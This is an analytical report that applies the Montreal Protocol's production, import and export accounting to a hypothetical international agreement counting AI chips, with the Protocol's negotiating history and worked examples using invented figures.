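# The Montreal Protocol's consumption formula applied to trade in AI chips

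## What the consumption formula counts and how AI chips reach data centres

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a treaty under which states phase out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The treaty limits how much of the controlled chemicals each country may produce and "consume" in a year. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

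AI chips raise a similar counting problem. A chip may be made in one country, built into a server in another, and installed in a third. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would track or limit these chips, and any country-by-country limit needs a rule for which country's total each chip counts towards. No published proposal appears to use the Protocol's formula for this, so this report applies it to chips as an original exercise.

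### The Protocol's definitions

States signed the Protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987 and have tightened it repeatedly since. At first, each party (a state bound by the treaty) had to keep its consumption of CFCs at or below its 1986 level. The limit fell to 25 per cent of that level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, with later dates for developing countries and an exception for uses that the parties agree are essential. The Protocol also set separate limits on production.

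*Article 1* of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, defines the terms in the consumption formula. A controlled substance is a chemical listed in the treaty's annexes, alone or in a mixture, unless it is inside a manufactured product. Production is the amount made minus both the amount destroyed by technologies that the parties have approved and the amount "entirely used as feedstock", meaning as raw material for other chemicals. Recycled material does not count as production. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports of controlled substances.

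So production in this sense is already a net figure. The definition leaves out CFCs used as feedstock, which factories convert wholly into other chemicals, because they are not available for refrigerators or spray cans. The original 1987 wording, which UNEP also keeps online, subtracted only what countries destroyed, and the parties added the feedstock deduction later.

The word "consumption" is a little misleading, because the figure measures supply, not use. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a CFC in December and stores it in tanks counts as having consumed 100 tonnes that year. If a factory uses the CFC in March, the next year's figure does not change. This is practical for governments, which can calculate consumption from producers' and customs records without inspecting refrigerators.

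### Weighting and adding

A tonne of one chemical can do far more damage to the ozone layer than a tonne of another, so the Protocol gives each ozone-depleting substance a weight, called its ozone-depleting potential, on a scale where CFC-11 is 1.0. CFC-113 has 0.8, CFC-115 has 0.6, and halon-1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, has 10. A note to the annex describes these values as estimates, and the parties can revise them.

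The procedure is in UNEP's text of *Article 3*. Each party takes the substances in one group of an annex, multiplies its yearly production of each by that substance's weight, and adds the results. It does the same for imports and again for exports. It then adds the production and import totals and subtracts the export total (though since 1993 it may not subtract exports to states outside the treaty). The Protocol calls the results "calculated levels". In symbols, for one group:

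*C = Σ wᵢ × (Pᵢ + Mᵢ − Xᵢ)*

Here *C* is consumption, *wᵢ* is the weight of substance *i*, and *Pᵢ*, *Mᵢ* and *Xᵢ* are the tonnes of it that the country produced, imported and exported in the year.

Take an invented country that makes CFC-11 and buys CFC-115 from abroad. All its exports go to other parties.

| | CFC-11 (weight 1.0), tonnes | CFC-115 (weight 0.6), tonnes | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
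| Production | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Imports | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| Exports | 400 | 100 | 460 |

Its consumption is 1,000 + 300 − 460 = 840 weighted tonnes. Without the weights, it would be 1,000 tonnes. The 160-tonne difference comes from the 400 tonnes of CFC-115 that stayed in the country, each of which counts for 0.4 less than a tonne of CFC-11.

Because the limit applies to the group's total, the country can choose which chemicals in the group to cut. Cutting 60 tonnes of CFC-11 lowers its consumption by the same amount as cutting 100 tonnes of CFC-115. The country cannot offset CFCs against halons, which form a separate group with their own limit.

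The formula can in principle be applied to any good for which the parties agree on a unit and a weight. In 2016 they extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many uses. They kept the same steps but weighted each gas by its global warming potential instead of its ozone-depleting potential.

### From factory to data centre

An accelerator is a chip, or a module of chips, built for the calculations that train and run AI systems. Examples include NVIDIA's H100 and H200 and AMD's MI325X.

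An AI chip's route to a data centre begins in a fabrication plant, or fab, where machines print circuits onto silicon wafers that the manufacturer then cuts into dies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. Taiwan therefore produces most of the world's AI chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* when they discuss how a treaty could include Taiwan.

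A logic die needs fast memory beside it. Three firms make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Packaging then joins the die and the memory stacks into one component. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. After packaging and testing, the result is a single finished accelerator with one performance rating, though it may contain a Taiwanese die and Korean memory.

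The accelerators then go to a server manufacturer, which mounts them on boards and adds ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. One common type of H100 server holds eight accelerators, and NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 system holds 72. The literature on chip agreements covers fabrication in much more detail than where servers are assembled. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, but don't specifically mention the server factory. Its location still matters for a trade formula, because accelerators arrive there as components and leave inside a larger product.

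AI chips end up in data centres, but information about their locations is incomplete. Scher and colleagues report that the United States and China are the centres of most frontier AI development, though this does not establish where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Knowing that an American cloud company owns a chip does not show which country the chip is in, and the facilities Epoch AI had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million chips. It was looking for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

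Government policy can also add border crossings to a chip's route. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider applications to export the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to China case by case, where it had previously presumed denial (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment before export. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 packaged in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer on these terms has to enter the United States first. In the same week President Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips and derivative products, subject to conditions, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review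 Policy for Exports* (2026).

### Why some authors want to count chips

The case for counting chips is that frontier AI is hard to build without large amounts of specialised hardware. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they use computing power as a proxy. Training a frontier system takes thousands of expensive chips, which only a handful of companies can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

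The proposals would use the count in different ways. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, have drafted a treaty that would ban AI training above a set amount of computation and track chips to verify the ban. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would track each top-end chip in a registry from fabrication to destruction, and let only states that meet international safeguards import such chips in large numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a third design, in which owners would register each chip and its location with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale.

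Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only two would cap production. The consumption formula is much cruder than a registry. It needs only yearly totals for each type of chip and produces one figure per country, which doesn't show which building the chips are in or who is running what on them.

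Improving algorithms are a serious objection to relying on any count of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a country whose stock of chips never grew could still train steadily more capable systems. Ozone policy did not have this problem, because advances in chemistry do not make a tonne of CFC-11 more destructive. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved enough to replace hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten think that as the dangerous amount of computing shrinks, finding hidden facilities becomes unworkable first, while tracking newly made chips holds up better. That is mildly encouraging for a formula based on yearly production and trade, though any limit expressed in chips would still need regular tightening.

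### The unit of account for chips

Applying the formula to chips takes two conventions, which hold from here on.

The first concerns the moment of production. A chip counts as produced once it is a finished accelerator, with logic and memory packaged together and tested. Bare dies and separate memory stacks are inputs, roughly like feedstock under the Protocol. US export rules draw a comparable line. They control high-bandwidth memory under a separate entry that does not cover memory already packaged with logic in a component that mainly does processing.

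One could instead count production from fabrication, where Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. If one country fabricated a die and another packaged it, the production would then count as the first country's instead of the second's. Neither country's consumption would change, provided every die ended up in a working accelerator, because the first country would also record an export and the second an import. As long as both steps take place in Taiwan, the two methods give the same figures.

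The second convention is that each accelerator has a weight according to its performance. US export rules already contain a candidate, total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result applies. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800,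 which is one of the thresholds at which US controls begin. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP.

The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. Scher and colleagues use it as their unit of measurement, and it can serve as the reference here, as CFC-11 does in the Protocol. An accelerator's weight is its TPP divided by 15,824, so one H100 is one weighted unit and a chip exactly at the 4,800 threshold is about 0.30 of a unit. A shipment of 1,000 H100s and 1,000 chips at the threshold contains 2,000 chips but comes to roughly 1,303 weighted units.

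US exporters already do much of this addition. The regulations, in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy, require licence applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each item they want to export, which is the sum of the TPP of every chip inside it.

TPP is an imperfect weight because it is a theoretical peak, and the US definition uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims. It also leaves out memory, which can decide how well a chip runs a large AI model. The January 2026 rule on sales to China addresses this by capping memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second as well as TPP at 21,000. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters but judge it less important than the rate of operations. Leaving out memory seems a fair simplification for a yearly national total, although two countries with equal totals could own hardware of rather different usefulness.

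## Why the Protocol capped production and consumption together

Once a counting unit is settled, an agreement on chips could limit what each country produces, what it consumes, or both. The governments that drafted the Montreal Protocol faced the same choice in 1986 and 1987. They argued about it for months, partly because it affected which countries' chemical companies would keep their customers, and eventually capped both.

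### The dispute over the formula

The disagreement predated the treaty talks. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and it later proposed international limits on particular uses, starting with aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway had similar domestic rules. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, preferred to limit the capacity of CFC factories, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The two sides still disagreed in March 1985, when states adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that set no limits.

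By April 1987, when a working group of government experts met in Geneva, the debate was mostly about national totals. Less than 2 per cent of CFCs and halons escapes during production, and most of the rest escapes when people use, test or throw away equipment containing them. Negotiators turned to national totals because these users were so scattered that governments could hardly monitor them, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989).

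UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) summarises the delegations' arguments that April. The EC wanted to control production. Its representative said that "what was not produced, could not be emitted", and that a CFC affects the ozone layer in the same way whichever country or product it comes from. The EC argued that limiting supply would push every user towards substitutes, and that the market would direct the remaining CFCs to the buyers who valued them most. It also argued that any limit had to be easy to enforce. Italy added that the EC's plan needed no verification measures.

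Switzerland preferred a limit on "adjusted production", or production corrected for trade, which is close to what the treaty now calls consumption. It also wanted a 50 per cent cut within five years. Sweden asked for a treaty that addressed every country's responsibility to use less. The EC was by then considering a limit on production plus imports, with no deduction for exports. Its representative warned that it would have extreme difficulty going any further towards consumption control. The draft article on control measures therefore included both versions in brackets, "combined annual production and imports" and "combined adjusted annual production".

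Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, explains the American rules using figures of 100 units produced, 5 imported and 10 exported. In a country with those figures, a production limit would apply to 100 units. Production plus imports would be 105, and consumption would be 95.

European and American producers had different commercial interests in how the limit was defined. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay, describes the EC of the late 1970s as the world's largest producer and exporter of CFCs. A production limit based on past output would have preserved European firms' export business, because no rival could expand its own output to take those customers. Under a consumption limit alone, exports would not have counted against the limit, so an American manufacturer that lost sales at home could have replaced them by taking customers from European firms abroad. American firms also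 had a large business to protect. According to the OECD, they sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year in 1987, when US industry used a third of world production. Under a production limit, each tonne they exported would have left a tonne less for customers at home.

Benedick (2005) told the Senate that the EC was the primary opponent of action, but he had negotiated against it for the United States, and the EC's point about emissions was sound in itself. Companies did not divide neatly by continent over whether to have limits at all. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 by supporting international limits, while Atochem of France opposed the treaty until the end. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, by Falkner, recounts that many observers suspected DuPont of wanting to create a market for its substitutes, on which it had spent some $70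 million in the late 1970s. Colombia's delegate complained in Geneva that the quarrel over production, imports and consumption seemed to have more to do with economic motives than with protecting the ozone layer.

A subgroup under Essam Hawas of Egypt then combined proposals from Sweden and the EC. In the first stage of its draft, each country would freeze production at the 1986 level and, separately, freeze imports. In the second stage, it would cut production and consumption by the same percentage, with consumption defined as production plus imports, minus exports and any amount destroyed. The draft left open how to count products containing CFCs and exports to non-parties. UNEP reports that the draft won wide acceptance, though delegates still had to consult their governments. The *Montreal Protocol* that states signed in September caps production and consumption from the start, with no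 separate freeze on imports. It subtracts destroyed chemicals when calculating production.

The OECD later explained that negotiators wanted to prevent commercial advantage from "flowing disproportionately to any particular region" and concluded that controlling both production and consumption was the most equitable method.

### What each cap restrains

If every country takes part, the two caps lead to the same world total. Every export is some other country's import, so imports and exports cancel when all countries' consumption is added up:

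*Σ C = Σ P + Σ M − Σ X = Σ P*

Halving every country's production has the same effect on the ozone layer as halving every country's consumption, except for slight differences due to goods in transit at the end of a year. This supports the OECD's account, since the main question left was who would bear the cuts.

Suppose one country makes the world's entire supply of a chemical, 1,000 tonnes a year. It keeps 200 tonnes and sells 600 to country A and 200 to country B. The parties agree to cut by half.

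With a production cap alone, the producer makes 500 tonnes. It can still keep its usual 200 for itself, leaving A and B to share 300 tonnes instead of 800, a fall of 62.5 per cent. A and B have no limits of their own, but what they get depends on how much the producer chooses to export and which of them pays more.

With a consumption cap alone, the producer may use 100 tonnes, A 300 and B 100. This limits production to 500 tonnes if the cap binds all three countries. But if B is exempt, as developing countries were for ten years under the Protocol, the producer can make as much for B as B will buy. If B buys 600 tonnes, production returns to 1,000.

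Together, the two caps close these gaps. The producer can make no more than 500 tonnes and use no more than 100, so if it produces at its limit, 400 tonnes are available for export. An exempt country B could still outbid A for them, but it could not cause the producer to make more.

### Allowances, transfers and blocs

The Protocol let a producing country exceed its production limit to meet developing countries' "basic domestic needs", at first by 10 per cent of its 1986 production and by 15 per cent once the 50 per cent cut took effect. The OECD explains that developing countries needed a supply of CFCs during their grace period, and the parties did not want them to build new factories to get it. The London text of 1990, in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium, keeps the 15 per cent allowance even after the limit falls to zero.

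This exception depends on two caps. A country that made 1,000 tonnes in 1986 and has to halve its production can make 650 tonnes, 500 under the limit and 150 for developing countries. Its consumption limit does not rise, so it cannot use the extra 150 tonnes at home. With a production cap alone, the parties would have needed another way to make sure the country exported the extra output.

The Protocol also allowed countries to transfer production rights to each other for "industrial rationalisation", as long as their combined total stayed within the limits. As limits tightened, some plants would become too small to run economically. Nangle gives the example of American plants supplying Canadian users after small Canadian plants had closed. If Canada transferred 20 kilotonnes to the United States, its production limit would fall by 20 and the American limit would rise by 20. Neither country's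 consumption would change, because the United States would export the extra 20 kilotonnes to Canada. Originally, at least one of the two countries had to have produced less than 25 kilotonnes in 1986, but the parties later dropped this condition.

The EC had insisted in Geneva that the treaty treat it as a single unit, and Article 2 of the Protocol partly does. Member states of a regional economic bloc may meet their consumption limits jointly, provided that all of them and the bloc itself are parties. Two members with limits of 100 tonnes each could consume 120 and 70, since their total of 190 is within the combined limit of 200. Trade between them cancels out, so the bloc doesn't need to track it to calculate the total. The clause does not cover production, for which members would have to use transfers.

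### From countries to companies

A national limit has no effect until a government divides it among companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in its 1988 rules, which Nangle describes in detail. The agency had considered auctioning permits, charging fees and banning particular uses. It chose free quotas based on each company's 1986 business, although it recognised that scarcity might bring those companies large profits. The country had only five CFC producers and about ten importers, and the many businesses that used CFCs needed no allowances.

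The EPA issued production allowances and consumption allowances. A company needed both to make each weighted kilogram of CFCs, but only consumption allowances to import it. A company that exported CFCs could apply to get back consumption allowances for the amount exported (from 1993, only for exports to parties). It did not get back production allowances, because the CFCs had still been produced.

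Suppose a company made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986, exported 10 of them and imported nothing. It receives 100 tonnes of production allowances and 90 of consumption allowances. It has to stop after making 90 tonnes because it has run out of consumption allowances. Once it exports 10 tonnes, it gets 10 tonnes of consumption allowances back and can use its remaining production allowances. The company's accounts thus follow the treaty formula without anyone calculating the national total first.

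The EPA also built the allowance for developing countries into this system. Each producer held "potential" production allowances equal to 10 per cent of its quota, rising to 15 per cent in 1998. It could use them only after showing that it had exported CFCs to another party.

The EPA first proposed to return consumption allowances when an export arrived abroad, because otherwise companies could ship large amounts in the last days of a period and no country would count them until the next one. The final rules returned the allowances when the shipment left the United States, which helped companies that had little time to use them.

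The EPA enforced the limits through company reports and inspections. Each excess kilogram was a separate violation, and if a producer failed to keep records, the agency could assume its plant had run at full capacity. A chip regulator might find that last rule useful, since it could estimate a packaging line's capacity more easily than it could search for missing chips.

### Where the caps would fall on chips

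This example for chips uses a world of three countries, only one of which produces accelerators. The producer resembles Taiwan (leaving aside whether Taiwan could join a treaty). The second country is a large importer like the United States, and the third is a late builder that has only recently begun to install data centres. The figures are invented, in thousands of weighted units, and production doubles every year.

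| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's production | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Producer's consumption | 50 | 200 |
| Large importer's consumption | 930 | 3,300 |
| Late builder's consumption | 20 | 500 |

Suppose the three countries freeze everything at Year 3 levels. For the producer, the production limit is the one that matters, because its consumption limit of 200 restricts only its own data centres and excludes the 3,800 units it exports. If the agreement capped consumption alone, only their customers' limits would restrain the producer's factories, which could keep expanding to serve any country without a limit.

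The EC asked for a production cap even though, like Taiwan, it was a large exporter. A cap based on past output makes it hard for competitors to enter the market, and Taiwan has a much larger share of its market than the EC ever had of its own. If some limit were coming anyway, Taiwan might well prefer one that also kept other countries from building their own packaging plants.

The consumption cap would constrain the large importer, the United States, most. With a production cap alone, it could keep buying as many chips as the producer was willing to sell, and American cloud companies could probably outbid most other customers. The United States also has some control over where chips go, because its export licensing rules apply to some shipments from other countries. It would therefore depend less on the producer's choices than an ordinary importer would, and the late builder would depend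 on both the producer and the United States.

A production cap would still be a problem for the large importer if it wanted to make its own chips, because it produced none in Year 3 and its limit would therefore be zero. The United States imposed an import duty on certain advanced chips in January 2026, which suggests that it would not accept such a limit for long. The Protocol's transfers offer a solution. If the producer transferred 500 units of production, the importer could package 500 chips at home and import 500 fewer, and its consumption would stay at 3,300. The 1987 draft contained another option, in brackets, which would have let a country without CFC production make as much as it was allowed to import. The importer would prefer this option because it would not need the producer's consent. But for chips, the option would raise world production capacity unless the producer's limit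 fell by the same amount.

The late builder gains something from its rivals' consumption caps. If the producer can use no more than 200 units and the large importer no more than 3,300, that leaves 500 of the 4,000 units produced for the late builder, and its rivals cannot outbid it for them. An allowance like the Protocol's would add 15 per cent of the producer's output, or 600 units, reserved for countries in the late builder's position. That would raise its supply to 1,100 units. In this example its purchases grew 25-fold in two years, so even that might not meet its demand for long.

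Joint fulfilment would suit the European Union as well for chips as it did for CFCs. Member states could share one consumption limit, so companies could put data centres wherever in the bloc they found power and land without using up any one country's quota.

A country like Taiwan would have to change the American allowance system before using it. Under the EPA's method, the producing country's companies would get 4,000 units of production allowances but only 200 of consumption allowances, and they need both to make a chip. They could make 200 chips, export them, get the consumption allowances back and make the next 200. They would have to repeat this 20 times a year to reach 4,000, and each chip they sold at home would shrink the next batch. This hardly mattered for American CFCs, because the two kinds of allowance largely overlapped. In a country that exports 95 per cent of its output,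 the regulator could keep the same yearly total by requiring a consumption allowance when a chip is sold for use at home instead of when it is made.

### The choice of base year

The Protocol's limits are percentages of what a country produced and consumed in an earlier base year. If every country cuts by the same percentage, each keeps the share of the total it had in that year, so countries have good reason to argue about which year to use.

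According to McDonald, combined production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the companies that reported to the main industry association fell below 600,000 tonnes in 1982 and rose to 806,476 tonnes in 1987. A freeze at the 1982 level would therefore have meant an immediate cut of over a quarter. The parties settled on 1986 as the baseline year. Nangle explains that 1986 was already over when the main talks took place in 1987, so no country could raise its limit by producing more during the negotiations.

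The Soviet Union had objected to using 1986 as the base year. It proposed referring only to years after the treaty's entry into force, which would have left time to expand first. The final text included a concession that fitted the Soviet five-year plan. A country could add to its 1986 production the output of plants that were under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, if its national legislation had already provided for them and it finished them by the end of 1990. Its consumption then had to stay at or below 0.5 kilograms per person. The United States could not have used this clause because it had consumed 0.84 kilograms per person in 1985.

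The 1986 base was also awkward for countries that had acted early. The United States had cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by more than 90 per cent after its 1978 ban, as *Ozone Diplomacy* notes. That reduction was already in its 1986 figures, so the country got no credit for it. Other countries could meet their first cuts cheaply by banning CFC aerosols, but McDonald points out that the United States no longer had that option.

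Later limits used later base years. OECD lists 1989 for a second group of CFCs and 1991 for methyl bromide, a pesticide. Developing countries' limits on methyl bromide start from their average for 1995 to 1998, so one unusual year matters less. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were replacing CFCs and whose use was growing, developed countries' base was their 1989 consumption plus 3.1 percent of their 1989 CFC consumption, a share the parties lowered to 2.8 percent in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Countries still disagreed over base years in July 2016, when the parties discussed hydrofluorocarbons in Vienna and, UNEP reports, drew up a table of the different base years and freeze dates that countries wanted.

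The problem is much worse for chips because production grows so fast. In the invented example, a freeze at Year 1 levels that took effect after Year 3 would force the producer to cut output by 75 per cent. The large importer would have to cut its yearly consumption by 72 per cent, from 3,300 to 930, and the late builder by 96 per cent, from 500 to 20. Governments would be unlikely to sign that. Yet using a future year as the baseline would encourage countries to buy as many chips as possible before that year ended, and with production doubling annually, each year's delay would double the limit.

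Negotiators could separate the total from the shares. Say they allow 4,000 units a year and use the base year only to divide them:

| | Shares from Year 1 | Shares from Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | 200 | 200 |
| Large importer | 3,720 | 3,300 |
| Late builder | 80 | 500 |

The producer's consumption limit is the same with either base year. The other two countries would disagree about which to use, and the late builder has far more at stake, because the earlier year would cut its quota by 84 per cent while the later year would cut the importer's by only 11 per cent. A late builder would probably also ask for credit for data centres already under construction, as the Soviet Union did for its factories. A formula like the one for HCFCs might help. Each country's base could be its past consumption plus an amount that depends on something else, such as population, so that a country with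 hardly any chips would not be held to that level.

China could also reasonably object that a base year in the mid-2020s would turn American export controls into a permanent treaty limit. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese purchases in any recent year partly reflect those restrictions. The Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier attributes under 6 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips to China. That figure measures ownership rather than yearly imports, and some owners are unknown, but such a base year would almost certainly give China a small share. An earlier base year would avoid the controls, but few of today's accelerators existed then, and the shares would depend on a much smaller and older market.

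## Netting worked through a chip supply chain

An accelerator may cross several borders before anyone uses it, and each country on the way may record it as an import. If the countries' records agree, the consumption formula still counts it only once, because each country subtracts what it exports.

### One equation for each country

Let *Pᵢ* be the weighted units that country *i* produces in a year. Let *Mᵢⱼ* be the imports it records from country *j*, and *Xᵢⱼ* the exports it records to *j*. Its consumption is:

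*Cᵢ = Pᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ − Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ*

To get the world total, add up these equations and pair each import record with the exporter's record of the same trade:

*Σ C = Σ P + Σ (Mᵢⱼ − Xⱼᵢ)*

Each bracket compares what country *i* recorded receiving from *j* with what *j* recorded sending to *i*. If both countries report the trade in the same units and in the same year, the bracket is zero. World consumption equals world production, as the last section assumed, only when every bracket is zero.

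For a smaller group of countries, only the trade inside the group cancels, so the group's consumption equals its production plus its net imports from everyone else. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), a yearly report from the treaty's administrative office, provides an example. By late August 2026, about two-thirds of the parties had submitted their data for 2025. Together they had produced hydrofluorocarbons equivalent to 19.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and consumed 386.1 million. The difference of 366 million tonnes is the group's net imports, presumably mostly from producers that had not yet reported. A chip agreement without Taiwan would similarly show high consumption and hardly any production.

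The paperwork is fairly simple. On the forms in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*, parties enter unweighted tonnes of each substance for the calendar year, and the Secretariat applies the weights afterwards. Under a chip agreement, countries could likewise report how many accelerators of each model they made, imported and exported, and a central office could apply the weights. If the parties later changed a model's weight, the office could recalculate every country's total from existing reports.

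### A thousand units

In this invented example, Taiwan makes 1,000 weighted units in a year. It keeps 100 and exports 700 to server factories in Mexico and 200 to Malaysia. The Mexican factories build the accelerators into servers, export 690 units to the United States and still hold 10 at the end of the year. Malaysia re-exports 50 of its 200 units to country D.

All five places are parties, so each may subtract all its exports. Customs officers count the accelerators inside servers, although the Protocol does not count chemicals inside finished products. Malaysia formally imports its 200 units, so the separate rule for goods in transit does not apply.

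| | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Mexico | 0 | 700 | 690 | 10 |
| United States | 0 | 690 | 0 | 690 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Country D | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,640** | **1,640** | **1,000** |

Imports add up to 1,640 units although only 1,000 exist, because 740 of them crossed two borders. In April 1987, the European Community was considering a rule that counted production plus imports without deducting exports. Under that rule, the five totals would add up to 2,640. Mexico's total would be 700, slightly more than that of the United States, where nearly all those 700 chips end up. Any limit calculated this way would in practice limit Mexico's server industry.

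With netting, the location of the server factories hardly affects American consumption. If the factories moved from Mexico to Texas, the United States would import 700 units directly and export none. Its consumption would rise from 690 to 700 because the 10 unsold units would now be in Texas. If the factories moved to Taiwan, Taiwan's consumption would rise to 110 and American consumption would stay at 690. A company therefore could not reduce the count for an American data centre by assembling its servers elsewhere.

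Despite its low figure, Mexico may have more than 10 units in the country at times. Its factories might hold 200 in June. The formula compares only the year's imports with its exports, so units that enter and leave within the same calendar year cancel out.

It also doesn't show what happened to the units that stayed. Some go into data centres and others into storage, so for a country that scraps no chips:

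*C = I + ΔS*

Here *I* is the number of units installed during the year and *ΔS* is the change in the number in storage. Malaysia's 150 units could all be running AI models, or they could all be unsold in storage, as CFCs can be.

### From customs values to units

These quantities are not estimates of what the four named places traded in 2025 or 2026. The dollar values in trade statistics could not simply replace them, for two reasons.

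One is that the same sum of money can buy very different numbers of accelerators. Suppose a country imports $3 billion worth of servers. If they are all eight-accelerator machines at $300,000 each, the country has bought 10,000 servers containing 80,000 accelerators. At $400,000 each, it has bought 60,000 accelerators. If half the money went on ordinary servers that contain none, the number falls to 30,000. (These prices are invented too.)

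The other reason is that the dollar values of imports and exports do not cancel out. A server factory adds memory, processors, cooling and its own profit, so each accelerator leaves Mexico in a product worth more than the one that arrived. Suppose the 700 accelerators Mexico imports cost $30,000 each, and the 690 it exports leave in servers worth $37,500 per accelerator. Mexico then imports $21.0 million of goods and exports $25.9 million. Its consumption in dollars is minus $4.9 million, although it has gained 10 accelerators. Every country that assembles servers for export would look as if it were running down its stock of chips.

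So a real version of the table would need a count of accelerators by model for each shipment. The performance totals in American licence applications are close to the data the formula requires, but they cover what a company hopes to send rather than what actually crossed the border.

### Packaging abroad

Taiwan dominates advanced packaging as well as fabrication, so dies made elsewhere may have to travel there before they become accelerators. Suppose a plant in Arizona makes 100 dies, sends them to Taiwan for packaging, and gets 100 finished accelerators back, each worth one weighted unit. The two ways of counting production give these figures:

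| | Production at the die | Production at packaging |
|---|---|---|
| US production | 100 | 0 |
| US imports | 100 | 100 |
| US exports | 100 | 0 |
| **US consumption** | **100** | **100** |
| Taiwanese production | 0 | 100 |
| Taiwanese imports | 100 | 0 |
| Taiwanese exports | 100 | 100 |
| **Taiwanese consumption** | **0** | **0** |

US consumption is 100 in both columns. In the second, the shipment of bare dies to Taiwan does not count as an export.

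The counting method does change each country's production, however, which matters if the agreement also caps production. Including the earlier example, Taiwan produces 1,000 units if they are counted at the die and 1,100 if they are counted at packaging. If Taiwan's production limit were 1,000, counting at packaging would force it to turn away the American dies or make 100 fewer accelerators from its own. Counting at the die would keep Taiwan within its limit, but the United States would need a production limit of at least 100. As the last section explained, the United States could have a limit of zero if it made no accelerators in the base year. Each government would therefore have a reason to prefer the method that counts the 100 units as the other's production.

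The comparison between dies and feedstock extends to trade. According to the Ozone Secretariat, a country that makes a controlled substance and exports it as feedstock leaves that amount out of both its production and its consumption. The importing country leaves it out too. One difference is that packaging a die creates a new controlled item, the accelerator.

All parties would have to count production and trade by the same method. If the United States counted production at the die but its customs service didn't record exports of bare dies, its calculated consumption would be 100 + 100 − 0 = 200, twice the number of chips it has. If both countries counted production, Arizona at the die and Taiwan at packaging, there would be 200 units of production for 100 accelerators. If the trade figures also included dies, Taiwan's calculated consumption would be 100 + 100 − 100 = 100, though every chip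 had gone back to Arizona.

Defects cause a smaller difference. Suppose five of the 100 packages fail their tests and 95 return. The United States has consumed 95 whether units are counted at packaging or at the die. Taiwan has consumed zero if they are counted at packaging, but five if they are counted at the die, because it imported 100 and exported 95. Those five are scrap, and Taiwan would have to prove that it destroyed them to clear its account.

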